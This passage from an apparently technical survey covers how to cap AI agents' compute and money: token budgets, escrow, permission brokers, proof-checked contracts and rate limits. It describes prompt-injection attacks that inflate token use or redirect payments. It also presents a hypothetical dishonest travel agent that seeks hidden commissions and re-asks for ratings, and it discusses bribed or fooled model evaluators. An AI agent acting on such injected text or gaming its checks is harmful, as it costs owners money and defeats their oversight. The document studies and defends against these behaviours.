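*H* = spent + reserved + held by subtasks + general pool + recovery pool

The table tracks one call in a task with a 500,000-token limit, a tenth of which goes into the recovery pool at the start. All figures are in thousands of tokens.

| After this step | Spent | Reserved | Held by subtasks | General pool | Recovery pool |
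|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 450 | 50 |
| First subtask opens | 0 | 0 | 60 | 390 | 50 |
| Gateway reserves a call | 0 | 20 | 40 | 390 | 50 |
| Call costs 5 | 5 | 0 | 55 | 390 | 50 |

Each row adds up to 500, so the agent can't use more than 500,000 tokens whatever an attacker does, provided the model provider enforces the limit on each call. If a call uses more tokens than were reserved for it, the Gateway ends the task, but only after the extra tokens have been used.

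The overall limit alone doesn't prevent one subtask from using up the tokens meant for the others. If every retry brought another 60,000 tokens from the general pool, an attacker who made the first subtask fail repeatedly could make it use seven budgets, or 420,000 tokens, leaving only 30,000 for the rest of the task. Under the actual rule, that subtask can use at most its original 60,000 plus the 50,000 in the recovery pool.

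The Host records each budget under the subtask, so the agent can't get more tokens by restarting, changing its name or making a new plan. If the Host tied budgets to the agent's identity instead, the agent could get a new budget by changing its name, just as someone could keep opening accounts with a buyer that trusts each new one with $100.

The recovery pool allows at most three attempts across the whole task. Neither successful attempts nor tokens left over from other subtasks refill it. Before each attempt, the Host checks the business records to see which actions went through, so the agent doesn't issue the same refund twice. It then gives the agent a new conversation built from verified facts, without the material it had isolated as suspicious.

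### Results under attack

Chen, Lyu and colleagues tested the defence on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in areas such as airlines, shops and banking. They compared an agent using the defence with one that had the same fixed graph of subtasks but no certificates, token budgets or recovery pool, so the comparison can't show whether the graph itself makes an agent better or worse.

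When nobody was attacking, Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of the 127 test tasks both with and without the defence. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 86% with the defence and 83% without it, a difference of about four tasks that could easily be chance. The defence changed total token use by less than 2% for either model. Results varied more within individual areas. With Qwen, for example, the defence raised token use by 9.1% on telecom tasks and lowered success on retail tasks by five percentage points.

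The attacks came through material the agent received while using its tools. One inserted up to four 128 KiB blocks of useless text into the conversation. Another enlarged a single tool result to as much as 512 KiB, and a third returned up to four false timeout errors. The table shows Qwen's results at each attack's highest intensity.

| Attack | Tokens per task, no defence | Tokens per task, with defence | Success, no defence | Success, with defence |
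|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated useless text | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| One oversized result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points higher | 3 points lower |
| False timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

The defence worked best against the oversized result, where it reduced token use by 76.9%. It kept token use between 201,400 and 219,300 at every result size tested, whereas token use without the defence rose steeply as the result grew. DeepSeek's token use fell by about 74% in the same test.

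Against repeated useless text, the defence cut token use by 22.5%, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Dividing average use by the success rate gives about 495,000 tokens per completed task with the defence, slightly more than the 482,000 without it. DeepSeek also completed fewer tasks with the defence under the heaviest versions of all three attacks.

Much of the defence's usefulness came from the recovery pool. The next table gives Qwen's success rates averaged over all intensities.

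| Attack | Without recovery | With recovery | Share of recovery pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated useless text | 21% | 58% | 39% |
| One oversized result | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| False timeouts | 31% | 55% | 32% |

Without recovery, an attacker who could no longer run up a large bill could still stop most tasks, so a strict budget alone would suit an attacker who wants to disrupt a business. The pool raised success by 24 to 41 points, and the agents used less than 40% of it on average.

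The attacks in these tests followed fixed scripts. An adaptive adversary might learn roughly how large the budgets are and try to exhaust the three recovery attempts. It still couldn't push spending above the overall limit, but the success rates could be lower. The defence also requires an owner who can list the subtasks in advance and check each one against reliable records. This is realistic for refunds and bookings but much harder for open-ended research.

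### Budgets that agents pass on

An agent may divide its work among other agents, which may delegate to still more. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, cite a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. They propose giving every agent a contract that states its task, the tools it may use, its limits on tokens, money and time, what counts as success, and when it must stop.

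An agent that delegates work can give out only the resources in its own contract. Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens, keeps 10,000 in reserve and gives 30,000 each to a researcher, an analyst and a writer. If the analyst creates two helpers, their combined budgets can't exceed 30,000. A hijacked agent therefore can't get more compute by creating helpers.

When the researcher finishes after using 18,000 tokens, the other 12,000 return to the reserve, which now holds 22,000 for any agent that needs more. This uses the budget well when the agents are honest, but a compromised agent could claim everything the others had saved. *Bounded Autonomy* avoids this by keeping leftover tokens out of its recovery pool.

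In the delegation test, three agents wrote reports on 50 topics. The budgets handed out never added up to more than the parent's budget, but one agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the system stopped it. Ye and Tan count tokens after each call, so a single large call can exceed the limit. Reserving the maximum beforehand prevents this, but it also blocks some calls that would have fit within the budget. If the Gateway has to reserve 20,000 tokens, an agent with 15,000 left can't make a call that would use only 5,000.

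In another experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and a second agent reviewed it. A contract limited the agents to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, while agents without a contract had no token limit and up to six rounds. The contract lowered average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The agents solved 37 problems with the contract and 42 without it. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

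The average of 3,461 tokens is 7% of the budget, so the token limit can't explain most of the saving. The limit on rounds and the prompts showing the agents how much they had left probably mattered more. These could also explain why, in a smaller experiment, agents writing crisis messages for 24 scenarios used 23% fewer tokens with contracts, at about the same quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it.

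A tight contract can also lower the quality of the work. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning solved 70%, while agents with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning solved 86%. All of these tests used versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, and current agents may get stuck in loops less often.

The agents did not have to pass a milestone to receive their budgets. Ye and Tan leave milestone-based contracts to future work. An owner could combine the two systems by releasing each helper's budget only after the Host has certified the previous step.

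### Setting the price of withdrawal in advance

Tranches are difficult to use when nobody can verify progress, or when a better offer may arrive after the two sides agree. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes a contract that either side can leave by paying a penalty fixed at the start. Neither side has to give a reason, so nobody has to verify one. A high penalty makes the contract nearly binding, while a penalty of zero lets either side leave freely.

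In the main example, a customer needs one job done and a supplier has room for one job. The customer will later get another quote, equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and expects to pay $50. The supplier will get another offer of between $0 and $110 and expects to earn $55. No binding price suits both, because the supplier wants at least $55 and the customer won't pay more than $50.

They can still agree on a price of $52.50 if the customer may withdraw for $30 and the supplier for $20. The supplier has to decide first. The contract then works like this:

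- The customer withdraws if the new quote is below $22.50, since the quote plus the $30 penalty is then less than $52.50. The chance of this is 22.5%.
- The supplier withdraws if its new offer is above about $87, which happens about 21% of the time.

The customer now expects to pay about $45.80 and the supplier to earn about $61.70, so both are better off than without a contract. The gain comes from letting each side take an unusually good outside offer and compensate the other.

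The supplier holds out for $87, even though leaving for any offer above $72.50 (the price plus its penalty) would pay better than completing the contract. It does so because, if it stays, the customer may still withdraw, which would free the supplier and pay it $30. Sandholm and Lesser show that contracts of this kind can benefit both sides despite such reluctance.

The arrangement suits agents that must act on incomplete information. An agent can accept a job after a rough calculation, then spend more compute on a careful one and withdraw if the job turns out unprofitable. It can also make offers to several suppliers at once and pay to leave all but one of the resulting contracts.

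Being able to withdraw from a commitment also limits the cost of an agent's mistakes. If an agent signs the wrong $10,000 contract and withdrawing costs $300, the owner loses only $300, provided they notice the mistake before the work is done or the money is paid. Similarly, a cancellable flight would help a family whose agent booked a holiday for the wrong weekend.

The penalties for leaving a deal can also rise with time, so that an agent becomes committed in stages. It might pay $50 to leave in the first hour, $300 later that day and $2,000 after a week. Sandholm and Lesser suggest rising penalties partly to keep agents from cancelling and remaking the same deals indefinitely.

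A penalty on the supplier also raises the amount a buyer can safely prepay, but only if the buyer can collect the penalty. A supplier that disappears with a prepayment won't pay the penalty either, so the buyer can collect it only if the supplier has already deposited the money with someone else.

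## Holding money and permissions in escrow

The buyer can also deposit its own payment with a third party, so that the supplier never holds money it hasn't earned. For the $10,000 order, escrow would work like this:

1. The two sides agree on the goods, the price, a deadline and who will check the delivery.
2. The buyer pays $10,000 to the escrow holder, which confirms to the supplier that the money has arrived.
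3. The supplier ships the goods.
4. The buyer or an independent inspector checks them.
5. If the goods pass, the holder pays the supplier. If they fail, or the deadline passes without a delivery, it refunds the buyer.
6. If the two sides disagree about the goods, the holder keeps the money until an arbitrator decides.

With escrow, a supplier that ships nothing isn't paid, and an honest supplier knows before shipping that the money is there. But the buyer has to trust the escrow holder with the whole $10,000, and both sides have to trust whoever checks the goods.

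### What a third party changes

Two parties exchanging goods for money on their own get stuck at the last step. An escrow holder that wants neither the goods nor the money can complete that step for them. Sandholm and Wang studied a third party that handles every exchange and one that gets involved only when an exchange fails. In both cases, the result depends on the fees, the cost of transfers and what a defector forfeits.

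Suppose the supplier earns $2,000 from the order and the buyer gains $1,000. Once the money is in escrow, a supplier that leaves gets nothing, so it does better by delivering as long as its share of the fee is below $2,000. Both sides can gain from the deal if the total fee is below $3,000 and they adjust the price to split the fee.

Even a much smaller fee can make escrow worse than paying in stages. With a 5% risk of cheating and checks at $2 each, sixteen prepayments had an expected cost of $62. Escrow with one check is cheaper only if the fee is below about $63, or 0.63% of the price, assuming the holder charges it only on completed deals.

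That comparison assumes perfect checks. The table shows how much a cheat takes on average by sending worthless goods if a check misses them one time in five.

| Arrangement | Each check has a fresh chance of catching the cheat | All checks catch the cheat or none do |
|---|---|---|
| One prepayment | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Sixteen prepayments | $781 | $2,500 |
| One escrow payment | $2,000 | $2,000 |
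| Sixteen escrow payments | $156 | $2,000 |

With prepayment, a cheat always gets the first stage of the commitment, and escrow protects that stage. Dividing the escrow into stages as well helps only if a later check can catch what the first one missed.

A third party that steps in only after a failure can be much cheaper than one involved in every deal. If arbitration costs $300 and one deal in twenty needs it, the average cost is $15 a deal. But the arbitrator needs a way to recover money from a party that has already left, such as a deposit it can seize or a payment it can reverse. As with a lawsuit, the victim won't pursue a small payment unless the loser covers the cost of arbitration.

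### An escrow standard for agents

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for escrow in jobs that agents do for each other. A client pays for the job, a provider does it, and an evaluator judges the result. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, holds the money and pays it out under fixed rules.

| State of the job | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| Open | The two sides set a price, and the client deposits the money or cancels |
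| Funded | The provider submits a reference to its work, or the evaluator rejects the job |
| Submitted | The evaluator approves the work or rejects it |
| Completed | The provider has the money, and the job is over |
| Rejected or expired | The client has its money back, and the job is over |

The client can't withdraw deposited money before the deadline, which protects a provider that has started work. After the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund if the job is still unfinished. The standard has no dispute stage, so a wrong decision is final.

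The client may act as its own evaluator and could then copy the finished work, reject it and take the refund. An independent evaluator may be biased toward approval, because in the sample code that accompanies the standard, its fee comes out of the payment to the provider. With a fee of 1%, the evaluator would earn $100 for approving the $10,000 job and nothing for rejecting it. A flat fee for either decision would remove this incentive.

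The escrow may also cover only a small part of what the client hands over. In one of the standard's examples, a client hires an agent to exchange one cryptocurrency for another. The agent's fee goes into escrow, but the client sends the money to be exchanged directly to the agent. If the fee is $50 and the agent disappears with $10,000, the client gets back only the $50. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) adds a second track for such jobs, in which the agent posts collateral before it handles the client's funds. Collateral of $10,000 would cover the whole loss, but an agent that can spare that much may have little reason to take the job.

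Escrow of this general kind is already in use. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) traces payments through the Agent Commerce Protocol, the Virtuals platform's escrow system. The money for every job passes through one shared contract, which deducts fees for the platform and the evaluator before paying the provider.

Bookings add a timing problem because the seller's deadline may differ from the escrow's. An airline may hold a seat until 6 p.m. while the escrow holds the money until 5 p.m. If the airline issues the ticket at 5:30, the buyer could have both the ticket and the refund. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) sets a separate deadline for issuing the ticket, early enough for the payment to become final before the buyer can reclaim the money. If the payment takes ten minutes to become final, the airline must issue the ticket by 4:50.

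The escrow described by Mohammadkhani and colleagues, whose company is the intended operator of the protocol, pays when the operator presents a signed receipt stating that the seller has delivered. The receipt identifies who made the claim, but it doesn't prove that the ticket being sold exists. They acknowledge this and offer a period for challenges, but they have not yet measured how the system performs.

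### Deceived, silent and bribed evaluators

An escrow contract can execute correctly and still pay for worthless work. In *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran the unmodified ERC-8183 escrow on a test blockchain, using document tasks whose results a program could check exactly. They compared three ways of deciding whether to pay before the deadline.

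| Who decides | Wrong work paid for | Correct work paid for |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator free to approve or reject anything | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A checking program that only the evaluator can start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The same program, which the provider can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The tests deliberately included false approvals and evaluators that never answered, so these failure rates aren't typical. A checking program stops false approvals, but honest providers still go unpaid if only the evaluator can start the program and never does. Letting the provider start it solves that problem, as long as the provider acts before the job expires or the client gets a refund.

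No such program exists for a market analysis or a logo. Sun and colleagues therefore also had language models judge 120 answers to users' requests. Based on earlier human ratings, 48 were good enough to pay for and 72 were not.

| Model | Poor answers approved, of 72 | Good answers not approved, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

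Among these models, those that approved fewer poor answers also rejected more good ones. A buyer using the most careful model would still have paid for 22% of the poor work and withheld payment for more than half of the good work. Stronger models may do better. Human ratings are also a rough standard, especially for answers near the boundary between good and poor.

Adding judges helped surprisingly little. Requiring both Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B to approve reduced the number of poor answers that passed only from 19 to 17. The two additional rejections occurred because Gemma gave no usable vote. It never voted against a poor answer that Qwen had approved. Adding a third model and deciding by majority raised the number of poor answers that passed to 34.

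Judges that share mistakes are worth fewer than their number suggests. If every pair of *n* judges has a correlation of *ρ* between its errors, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8 and a hundred are worth just under 2. As with repeated checks by a single model, a different kind of check would help more.

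Mao and colleagues describe four attacks a provider can use to get bad work approved: bribing the evaluator, secretly controlling it, flooding the pool with its own evaluators, or adding one just before the assignment becomes final. Participants in the *ERC-8183* discussion forum suggest choosing evaluators at random from those that have put up a deposit, and taking the deposit from any that judge badly. Random choice keeps a client or provider from picking an accomplice in advance, but the deposit has to be large.

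Suppose an attacker gains *g* if a payment is falsely approved, the payment needs *t* approvals, and each evaluator who falsely approves it has a probability *q* of losing its deposit. Sun and colleagues show that buying the approvals is unprofitable if each deposit is larger than *g*/(*tq*). For the $10,000 order, with a 50% chance of losing the deposit, a single evaluator would have to deposit $20,000. Three evaluators who must all approve would need to deposit about $6,700 each, for the same total.

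The evaluator must also post a separate deposit for each job. If it backed ten jobs with the same $20,000, it could sell ten false approvals and lose the deposit only once. No deposit protects against false approvals from an honest evaluator that the provider has fooled, because the evaluator doesn't know they are false.

All this money sits idle while the work goes on. If capital costs 10% a year and the job takes 30 days, locking up the buyer's $10,000 costs about $82 and the evaluator's $20,000 another $164. Splitting the work into sixteen consecutive jobs of $625, each with a $1,250 evaluator deposit, would cut the month's total to about $15. However, a participant in the *ERC-8183* forum points out that each job in the standard runs only once, from deposit to decision. The two sides would have to set up sixteen jobs, and the supplier would have no assurance that the later ones would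 follow.

Some faults appear only after the evaluator has approved the work, so the holder can release most of the money on delivery and keep the rest for a while. Mohammadkhani and colleagues include delayed payments to sellers and a reserve for refunds. Keeping back $1,000 for a month would cover a small defect in the $10,000 order, but not a delivery that turns out to be worthless.

### Holding a permission in escrow

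An owner can apply the same idea to its agent's permissions. In capability escrow, which isn't an established term, a trusted component holds a credential or permission and makes it available for one purpose after verifying a stated condition.

Suppose a company wants its agent to pay suppliers from an account that holds $200,000. A separate program keeps the key that signs transfers, and a manager has approved an invoice for $10,000. The payment then goes through these steps:

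1. The agent drafts a transfer and names the invoice it is meant to pay.
2. The program looks up that invoice in the company's accounts. It ignores any copy the agent supplies.
3. It checks that the payee's account number and the amount match, that the approval still stands and that nobody has paid the invoice already.
4. It marks the invoice as being paid, so that a second request can't use it.
5. It signs this one transfer and sends it to the bank.
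6. If the bank confirms the transfer, the program marks the invoice as paid. If no answer arrives, it asks the bank what happened before trying again.

The program releases a signature on one transfer and never shows the agent the key. If it handed over the key after step 3, the agent could show a genuine invoice and then sign a different transfer.

The usual alternative is a standing credential, which the agent keeps and can use at any time.

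| Event | Agent holds the key | Program holds the key |
|---|---|---|
| An email with hidden text gives a new account number | Attacker may take up to $200,000 | Program refuses |
| The agent types $100,000 instead of $10,000 | Company overpays by $90,000 | Program refuses |
| The supplier sends the same invoice twice | Company may pay twice | Program refuses the second payment |
| A manager approves a fake $10,000 invoice | Company loses $10,000 | Company loses $10,000 |

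The condition protects the company only if the agent can't change the records used to check it. An agent that can edit suppliers' bank details could enter an attacker's account number and then draft a transfer that matches it.

Several recent designs contain parts of this arrangement. In *CapSeal* (2026), a broker holds the secrets, and an agent can use them only through restricted web requests or remote logins that the broker carries out. The broker also grants and enforces each permission and keeps the record, so an attacker who took over the broker could misuse the secrets and perhaps hide the misuse.

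*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) gives an agent a lease tied to a specific task, a set of objects and a list of permitted operations. The lease ends if the task or object changes, the risk rises or someone withdraws approval. The agent also loses its power to make changes if a person takes over. A standing credential would keep working in all these cases. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* likewise recommends smaller permissions, on the grounds that controls designed for people give agents too much access for too long.

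A signed permission is not enough if the agent can copy it. Two copies of an agent could each present the same $10,000 permission to a different server and spend $20,000 in total. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes keeping a lasting record of the budget, reserving part of it before each action and settling the amount afterwards. The fourth and sixth steps of the bank transfer do the same for a single invoice.

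### Contracts that require a proof

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) allows conditions much more complicated than matching an invoice by making the agent prove that each action respects its contract. A program called the Airlock holds the money and credentials and isolates the agent, so that the agent can act only through the tools in the contract. The agent has to find each proof, which is usually far harder than checking it.

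In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000 of the family's money, including fees. It may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and it may send the family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee.

Before a tool call runs, the agent must prove a statement that the Airlock writes. If *s* is the current state, *i* the input to the tool and *C* the contract's rules, the core of the statement is:

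for every state *s*′ that the call could lead to, *C*(*s*′) is true

A model of each tool specifies which states are possible, including those in the middle of a call. The proof must also allow for facts the agent can't see and for changes that happen while the Airlock checks it. If the agent has a budget of €2,000 and has booked a hotel for €900, then to make a second booking of *x* euros it must prove that 900 + *x* ≤ 2,000. The contract doesn't have to limit the price of each night, because the agent can divide the budget as it likes.

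Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a dishonest agent:

- It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists. The agent then requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same recorded answer.
- It books another hotel, rated 8, for €900.
- It reads an email containing a prompt injection and tries to send the passport to an attacker. The Airlock refuses, because the recipient isn't the consulate.
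- It asks for its fee while the visa application is still pending, and the Airlock refuses again. Once the hotel bookings and visa are in place, the agent proves that the job is complete and the agency receives €300. The family has no chance to withhold it.

If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass before it decides, the family gets the €300 back. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the commission or the prompt injection, because it checks only whether the action could break a rule.

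Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the rules hold throughout the contract whatever the agent does, and that the agency gets paid only if the recorded goal has been met. They checked the mathematics in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. An agent can't take even a harmless action unless it finds the necessary proof, and they haven't tested whether agents can find these proofs quickly enough, or what the arrangement would cost.

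The proofs are about the Airlock's records, which can be wrong. If a hotel confirms a booking it never made and the Airlock accepts the confirmation, the agent can give a valid proof that its job is done. The agency then collects €300 and the family has no room. The hotel ratings come from a language model that both sides chose in advance, and flattering photos could mislead it. Recording the model's rating prevents the agent from asking repeatedly to get a better one, but the rating can still be wrong.

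Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the model on misleading examples beforehand and naming who is responsible for each assumption. For example, the hotel might be responsible for honouring its confirmations, with a deposit to cover failures.

The rules can also leave out something the family needs. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel, but doesn't require their dates to match, allows a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues propose having another agent search for such outcomes before anyone signs.

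Their own travel contract has a gap of this kind. It lets the agent book hotels before the consulate decides on the visa, and only the €300 fee is returned if the visa is refused. If the bookings are nonrefundable, the family could lose up to €2,000 without anyone breaking a rule. A clause allowing only cancellable bookings until the visa arrives would prevent this.

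## Rate limits and spending caps

A rate limit works without anyone judging whether a payment is honest. It needs only a running total and a clock, whereas escrow and tranches need someone to check a delivery or a milestone. If an agent can spend at most $50 an hour, an attacker who takes it over can't spend faster than that, however good the deception. But the limit only slows the theft, so someone still has to notice it and stop it.

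### The token bucket

The usual way to set a rate limit is the token bucket, an algorithm that engineers also use to control traffic on computer networks. (A token here is a unit of allowance, not a fragment of text.) Applied to an agent's spending, it works like this:

1. The agent starts with an allowance of *b* dollars, which is also the most the bucket can hold.
2. The allowance refills at *r* dollars an hour until it is back at *b*.
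3. When the agent requests a payment, a program compares the amount with the current allowance.
4. If the allowance covers the payment, the program subtracts the amount and lets the payment through. Otherwise it refuses the payment, or holds it until the allowance is large enough.

If an attack starts when the bucket is full and the owner stops it after *T* hours, the attacker can take at most

*b* + *rT*

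If an agent has a $200 allowance that refills at $50 an hour, and six hours pass before someone notices the exploitation, the owner can lose at most $200 + $50 × 6 = $500. This limit is the same whether the account holds $1,000 or $200,000.

| Time until the owner stops the attack | *b* = $200, *r* = $50 | *b* = $100, *r* = $50 | *b* = $200, *r* = $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $250 | $150 | $225 |
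| 6 hours | $500 | $400 | $350 |
| 1 day | $1,400 | $1,300 | $800 |
| 1 week | $8,600 | $8,500 | $4,400 |

The formula multiplies the refill rate by the detection time, so halving either one saves the same amount. The starting allowance matters only in short attacks. If nobody checks the account for a 30-day month, a limit of $50 an hour allows a loss of $36,200.

If the agent rarely reaches its limit in normal work, alerting the owner when a payment is refused can shorten the detection time. An attacker who tries to take everything at once then triggers an alert within minutes, after taking about $200. A careful attacker has to leave room for the company's own purchases, which draw on the same allowance. If those average $30 an hour, the attacker can take only about $20 an hour without causing refusals, or $3,360 over a week. The refill rate should therefore be only a little above normal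 spending.

The bucket has to be at least as large as the largest payment the agent makes without special approval. A $200 bucket would never allow a $10,000 order. If the company splits that order into sixteen payments of $625, a $625 bucket is enough, but if it refills at $50 an hour, the last payment can't go out until nearly eight days after the first.

A simpler kind of limit resets at a fixed time. If a $1,200 daily cap resets at midnight, an attacker can take $1,200 just before midnight and another $1,200 just after. The bucket in the example never releases more than $1,400 in any 24 hours.

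### Types of cap and how attackers evade them

Every cap counts something, and an attacker can try to spend in a way that it doesn't count.

| Cap | How an attacker can still take $10,000 | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per transaction | Makes 100 payments of $100 | A cap per day |
| $1,000 per day | Takes $100 a day for 100 days | A lifetime cap |
| $500 per payee | Opens 20 accounts and has the agent pay each one | A cap on all payees together |
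| $10,000 over the agent's lifetime | Takes it all in one payment | A cap per transaction or per day |
| $500 per agent | Deceives 20 agents with the same owner | A cap on all the owner's agents |

A lifetime spending cap eventually stops legitimate work too, and someone then has to renew it. Each renewal gives the owner a chance to review what the agent has been buying.

The documentation of the payments company Dakota describes a system in which each payee can have a separate budget. Adding a payee would therefore raise the agent's total spending power without anyone approving a larger amount, so an owner can add one only if the rule also has a ceiling on the total amount or number of payments. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unused budget. Removing a payee is always allowed, since this can only reduce what the agent may spend.

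Twenty agents with the $200 bucket described above could together lose $10,000 in six hours. This could realistically happen if they all run on the same model, because a trick that works on one will probably work on the others. The owner needs a bucket for each agent and a larger one that they all share.

Limits can also count actions, such as emails sent or records changed. These limits are less useful when a single action can do all the damage. For example, an agent limited to one database command an hour can still delete the database with its first command.

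### Using up the limit to block honest work

An attacker can disrupt a business by using up its agent's spending limit. Suppose the attacker tricks the agent into spending its $200 allowance on worthless data, and then each new $50 as it arrives. The agent can no longer buy a $150 part that the company needs. If the attacker is the one selling the data, they also profit.

The owner can protect essential purchases by dividing the allowance. For example, approved suppliers might get a bucket of $150 that refills at $35 an hour, and everyone else a bucket of $50 that refills at $15. The total is unchanged, but over six hours an unknown seller can take at most $140, none of it from the money set aside for approved suppliers. But legitimate purchases from new sellers reach their limit sooner.

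Payments that never complete can also block the agent. If the program subtracts money from the allowance when the agent places an order, an attacker can tie up the allowance with orders the attacker never fills. The program should return the money when an order expires.

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, a guide for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends slowing an agent down as it approaches its daily budget and stopping it completely only when a session runs out of control. Slowing the agent lets it continue if it is busy with legitimate work. It also gives an attacker more time, so the alert should go out when the slowdown starts.

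### Where to enforce a limit

If an owner writes "never spend more than $100 at a time" in the agent's instructions, the agent may still exceed the limit because the model misreads an amount or a prompt injection overrides the instruction.

A check in the agent's code is more reliable than one that depends on the model. *Hardening x402* (2026), for example, puts a spending policy and a guard against repeated payments in the payment software, to supplement defences in the rest of the agent. But an attacker who takes over the agent's machine can remove such a check, and one who steals the wallet's key can pay without using the agent's software.

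| Where the limit is | Planted text misleads the model | Attacker controls the agent's machine |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | May fail | Fails |
| In the agent's code | Holds | Fails |
| In the wallet, bank or gateway | Holds | Holds |

Fireblocks, which provides cryptocurrency wallets to businesses, uses the last arrangement. Its payment agent has no spending limit in its own code and never holds the wallet's private key. The agent sends each payment to Fireblocks for signing, and Fireblocks first applies the owner's rules. These can include a cap per transaction, a cap per hour or day, a list of permitted recipients, and an amount above which a person must approve the payment.

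The agent checks by default whether the wallet holds enough money, but this check doesn't cap spending. Fireblocks warns that without a rule, "a funded vault pays whatever the merchant quotes". A per-transaction cap would have stopped the trading agent Lobstar Wilde from sending its entire holding with one command, regardless of what the agent meant to do.

Fireblocks also recommends keeping little money in each agent's wallet and topping it up on a schedule. The agent then cannot spend more than the balance, even if the owner has written the rules badly. If the owner adds $50 an hour, up to a maximum balance of $200, the balance alone works as a token bucket.

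Anyone who can change the rules can still remove the protection, so Fireblocks advises requiring two people to approve any change. It also suggests giving each agent a separate wallet, so that an attacker who takes over one agent can't reach the others' money.

AWS gives similar advice about compute. It recommends that the gateway between the agent and its tools enforce budgets before each call, with separate limits for each round of reasoning, each task and each day.

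### A catalogue of budget overruns

Many owners have no effective limit. For *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) searched the public issue trackers of 21 popular open-source projects for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 reports from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 63 describe confirmed cases of agents overspending on computation in real use. The other 47 are mostly requests for budget controls or developers admitting that they were missing. A second person independently classified the reports and agreed with Khan about their type 89% of the time.

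The overruns were accidents, not attacks. The most expensive cost a single user about $2,150, and another user lost $235 in four days to a fault in Claude Code. Khan sorted all 110 reports by cause:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps retrying a failed step | 27 |
| The software hides or miscounts costs | 22 |
| The conversation grows, and each call sends it again | 13 |
| Stored data multiplies the cost | 13 |
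| The software has no working budget control | 12 |
| An agent delegates to several helpers that spend at once | 11 |
| The software silently ignores a setting | 6 |
| Images or other media inflate the input | 6 |

These counts are rough, since the two people agreed only moderately about causes. The catalogue also can't show how common overruns are, because Khan searched for them. In a separate sample of 20 popular projects chosen without those search words, 12 had similar reports, so the problem isn't confined to a few badly written programs.

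Khan's proposed fix reserves the most a call could cost before making it, as the Gateway in *Bounded Autonomy* does. In one test, five existing tools exceeded the budget in all 30 runs, while Khan's program never did. Some of the tools counted steps instead of dollars, and others checked the cost only after each call.

The new part of the fix is for agents that share a budget. If three agents check the balance at the same moment, each may find enough money for its own call, and together they overspend. Programmers can prevent this with a lock that makes the agents take turns, but they sometimes forget it. Khan wrote the budget in the programming language Rust so that a program that copies a budget or spends it twice won't compile.

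He tested this with three helpers whose calls cost 23 units each (a unit is $0.00001). The program reserved 31 units per call to be safe.

| Version | Budget | Helpers that ran | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Rust, budget divided in three | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust, budget divided in three | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Only the version without a lock overspent, and it did so in all 30 trials. But splitting the 60 units among three helpers left each with 20, too few to reserve a call, so no work got done. A shared budget wastes less because it still has 37 units after the first call, enough for one more helper if that helper waits.

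The spending cap limits the cost of an overrun whatever the cause, although it doesn't fix the loop or other underlying fault. The Rust design adds less. By Khan's own account, it makes the mistake with shared budgets impossible but removes only one of the eight causes, the lack of a working budget control. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter worked just as well. None of the 21 projects is written in Rust, so they would have to rewrite their budget code to benefit.

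Several ways to overspend remain:

- Some models produce hidden reasoning that the provider charges for but that the limit on output doesn't cover. A call can then cost more than the program reserved.
- The provider may report usage wrongly or change how it counts tokens.
- If the user cancels a response midway, the final usage figure may never arrive.
- Copies of an agent running in separate processes don't share the budget.

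Khan also says the design does not defend against an attacker who can create new budgets or craft inputs that distort the cost estimate. The default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost, so it blocks calls the budget could cover.

### Agent payment controls in late 2026

Card payments and blockchain payments enforce limits differently. With a card, the issuer can give the agent a restricted credential and check the merchant, amount and expiry date before any money moves. On a blockchain, the program that records who owns a stablecoin checks only what the payer signed. You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Unbound*, call the difference between what the user allowed and what the signature allows the authority gap. They derived which limits hold for 12 kinds of authorisation and tested them on local copies of real contracts. All 31,800 trials matched their predictions.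 Four of the 12 show how much the choice matters:

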